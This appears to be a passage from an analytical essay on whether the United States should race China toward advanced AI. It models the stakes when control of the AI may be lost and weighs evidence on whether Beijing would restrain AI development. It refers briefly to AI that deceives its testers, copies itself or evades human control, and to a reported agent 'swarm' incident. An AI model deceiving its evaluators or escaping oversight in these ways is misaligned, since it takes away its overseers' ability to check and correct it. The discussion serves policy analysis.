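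Kahl's position holds only if an advantage in one contest carries over to the others slowly or not at all. In that case, premise 1 becomes vague, because a rival can be close in one contest and far behind in another. Premise 3 also becomes weaker, because losing one contest would do limited harm.

The effect of political control depends on what the United States and China are competing over. Censorship should hardly affect robots, but it could make Chinese chatbots less attractive to foreigners who want honest answers about politics. Censorship would do the most harm abroad if China won the contest to supply the world with cheap models. Pausing frontier AI development in the United States would have little effect on that contest.

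### If nobody can control the winner's AI

Some people on AI safety forums ask whether a Chinese lead would be much worse than an American one if neither side could control the AI it built. On this view, whichever side won the race would cause a disaster, and its politics would hardly matter.

The race model makes this more precise. If both sides would build AI with the same safety *s*, the difference between winning and letting the rival win is

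*s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*

Suppose *e* is 0.8, so a Chinese success would be very bad but better than a disaster. The difference between winning and losing is 0.72 if there is a 90% chance of keeping the AI under control, but only 0.08 if the chance is 10%. So the more someone worries about losing control, the less China's political system should count as a reason to hurry.

The best reply is that the two sides might not be equally careful. Suppose the Americans have a 30% chance of keeping control of their AI and the Chinese a 10% chance. If the same enmity makes a Chinese win with control worth 0.2, against 1 for an American one, then the expected value is 0.3 for an American win and 0.02 for a Chinese win, a difference of 0.28. But 0.2 of that difference would remain even if the winner's politics didn't matter, because the Americans would still be more likely to keep control. The argument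 for racing would then depend mostly on evidence that American developers are more careful.

In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei writes that projects associated with the Party would run risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". The evidence for this is mixed. Chinese models have weaker safeguards against misuse, but a model that refuses to help hackers won't necessarily stay under human control. The swarm that alarmed Amodei was OpenAI's, and he writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Companies also have to give up some caution to race, so American companies could lose the greater caution that was supposed to justify racing.

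Another reason to worry about who leads is that AI might become powerful enough to entrench a government years before it becomes uncontrollable. The Party could then use it to watch and punish people more thoroughly, as Anthropic warns. But democracies face this danger too. Amodei admitted it was "somewhat awkward" for him to say so, but he lists AI companies themselves as the next risk after authoritarian governments, because they control the data centres and can influence tens or hundreds of millions of users.

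This position is compatible with weak forms of all three premises. It holds only if the chance of losing control is high and roughly equal on both sides.

### Whether the Party would restrain AI itself

Some forum writers go further and argue that a party determined to keep power should see a superintelligence as the most dangerous rival it has ever faced. It would then restrain Chinese AI out of self-interest, and the worst features of its rule would make it better at preventing runaway AI than a government that leaves companies alone. If they are right, premise 2, that China won't slow down, is wrong.

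The Chinese Communist Party has the means to stop a developer. Chinese regulators already review chatbots before release, and the government has previously curbed the country's largest technology companies. An American president who wanted to halt a company's research would probably have to fight the company in court.

There is less evidence that Beijing wants to use this power against uncontrollable AI. Xi Jinping said during his visit to Washington in September 2026 that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Trump, by contrast, has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. But Xi's statement was easy to make, because it doesn't commit China to delaying anything.

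The US and Chinese governments have made some progress in talks. In 2025 they were fighting a trade war, but by September 2026 their negotiators were discussing AI alongside economic issues. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls these exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". A few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents, though the Chinese statement was a single page with few details (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The White House announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

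*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, gave more detail on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. These steps would be useful, but neither requires a country to slow down, and an incident channel helps mainly after something has gone wrong. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. It is hard to judge whether China would accept limits when the United States isn't offering to accept them either.

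China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", Stan reports. This is weak evidence that Beijing would refuse to slow down, because Amodei had also asked Washington to deny China chips. A government could reject those terms and still accept fairer ones.

China's policies at home are stronger evidence against the claim. The government has softened its rules, helped developers get training data, and removed the instruction to watch for AI that can deceive people or copy itself from its 2025 standard. The most telling sign is that Xi has encouraged open-source development, even though a model cannot be taken back once it is published. A government seriously worried about losing control of AI would presumably be more careful about letting companies give their best models away.

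One explanation is that Chinese leaders don't expect superintelligence, as Alexander argues, and so have no reason yet to fear it. *Contra Scott* warns that this could change quickly, and notes that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, already believes in superintelligence. But coming to believe in it wouldn't necessarily make leaders show restraint. They would have a new reason to get superintelligence first as well as to stop it, and fear of an American victory would favour trying to get it first.

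The Party might also fail to notice the danger in time. Censors can search for a forbidden sentence, but a model that misleads its testers may give acceptable answers. Officials would have to report the problem to superiors who want China to catch up, and engineers who went to the press could be punished. Public whistleblowing is easier in the United States, but it helps only if someone acts on the warning.

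The claim is therefore plausible as a prediction about how the Party might react to an obvious threat, but there is little sign that it is restraining AI for this reason now. A decision to hold back a leading Chinese model because it had evaded human control in tests would be much better evidence, as would an offer to let outsiders check that China was keeping to a pause. Alexander suggests that chips that report their location could help monitor a pause. He also suggests using them to enforce American export controls, so Beijing would have to trust that the chips monitoring a pause weren't helping Washington do that too.
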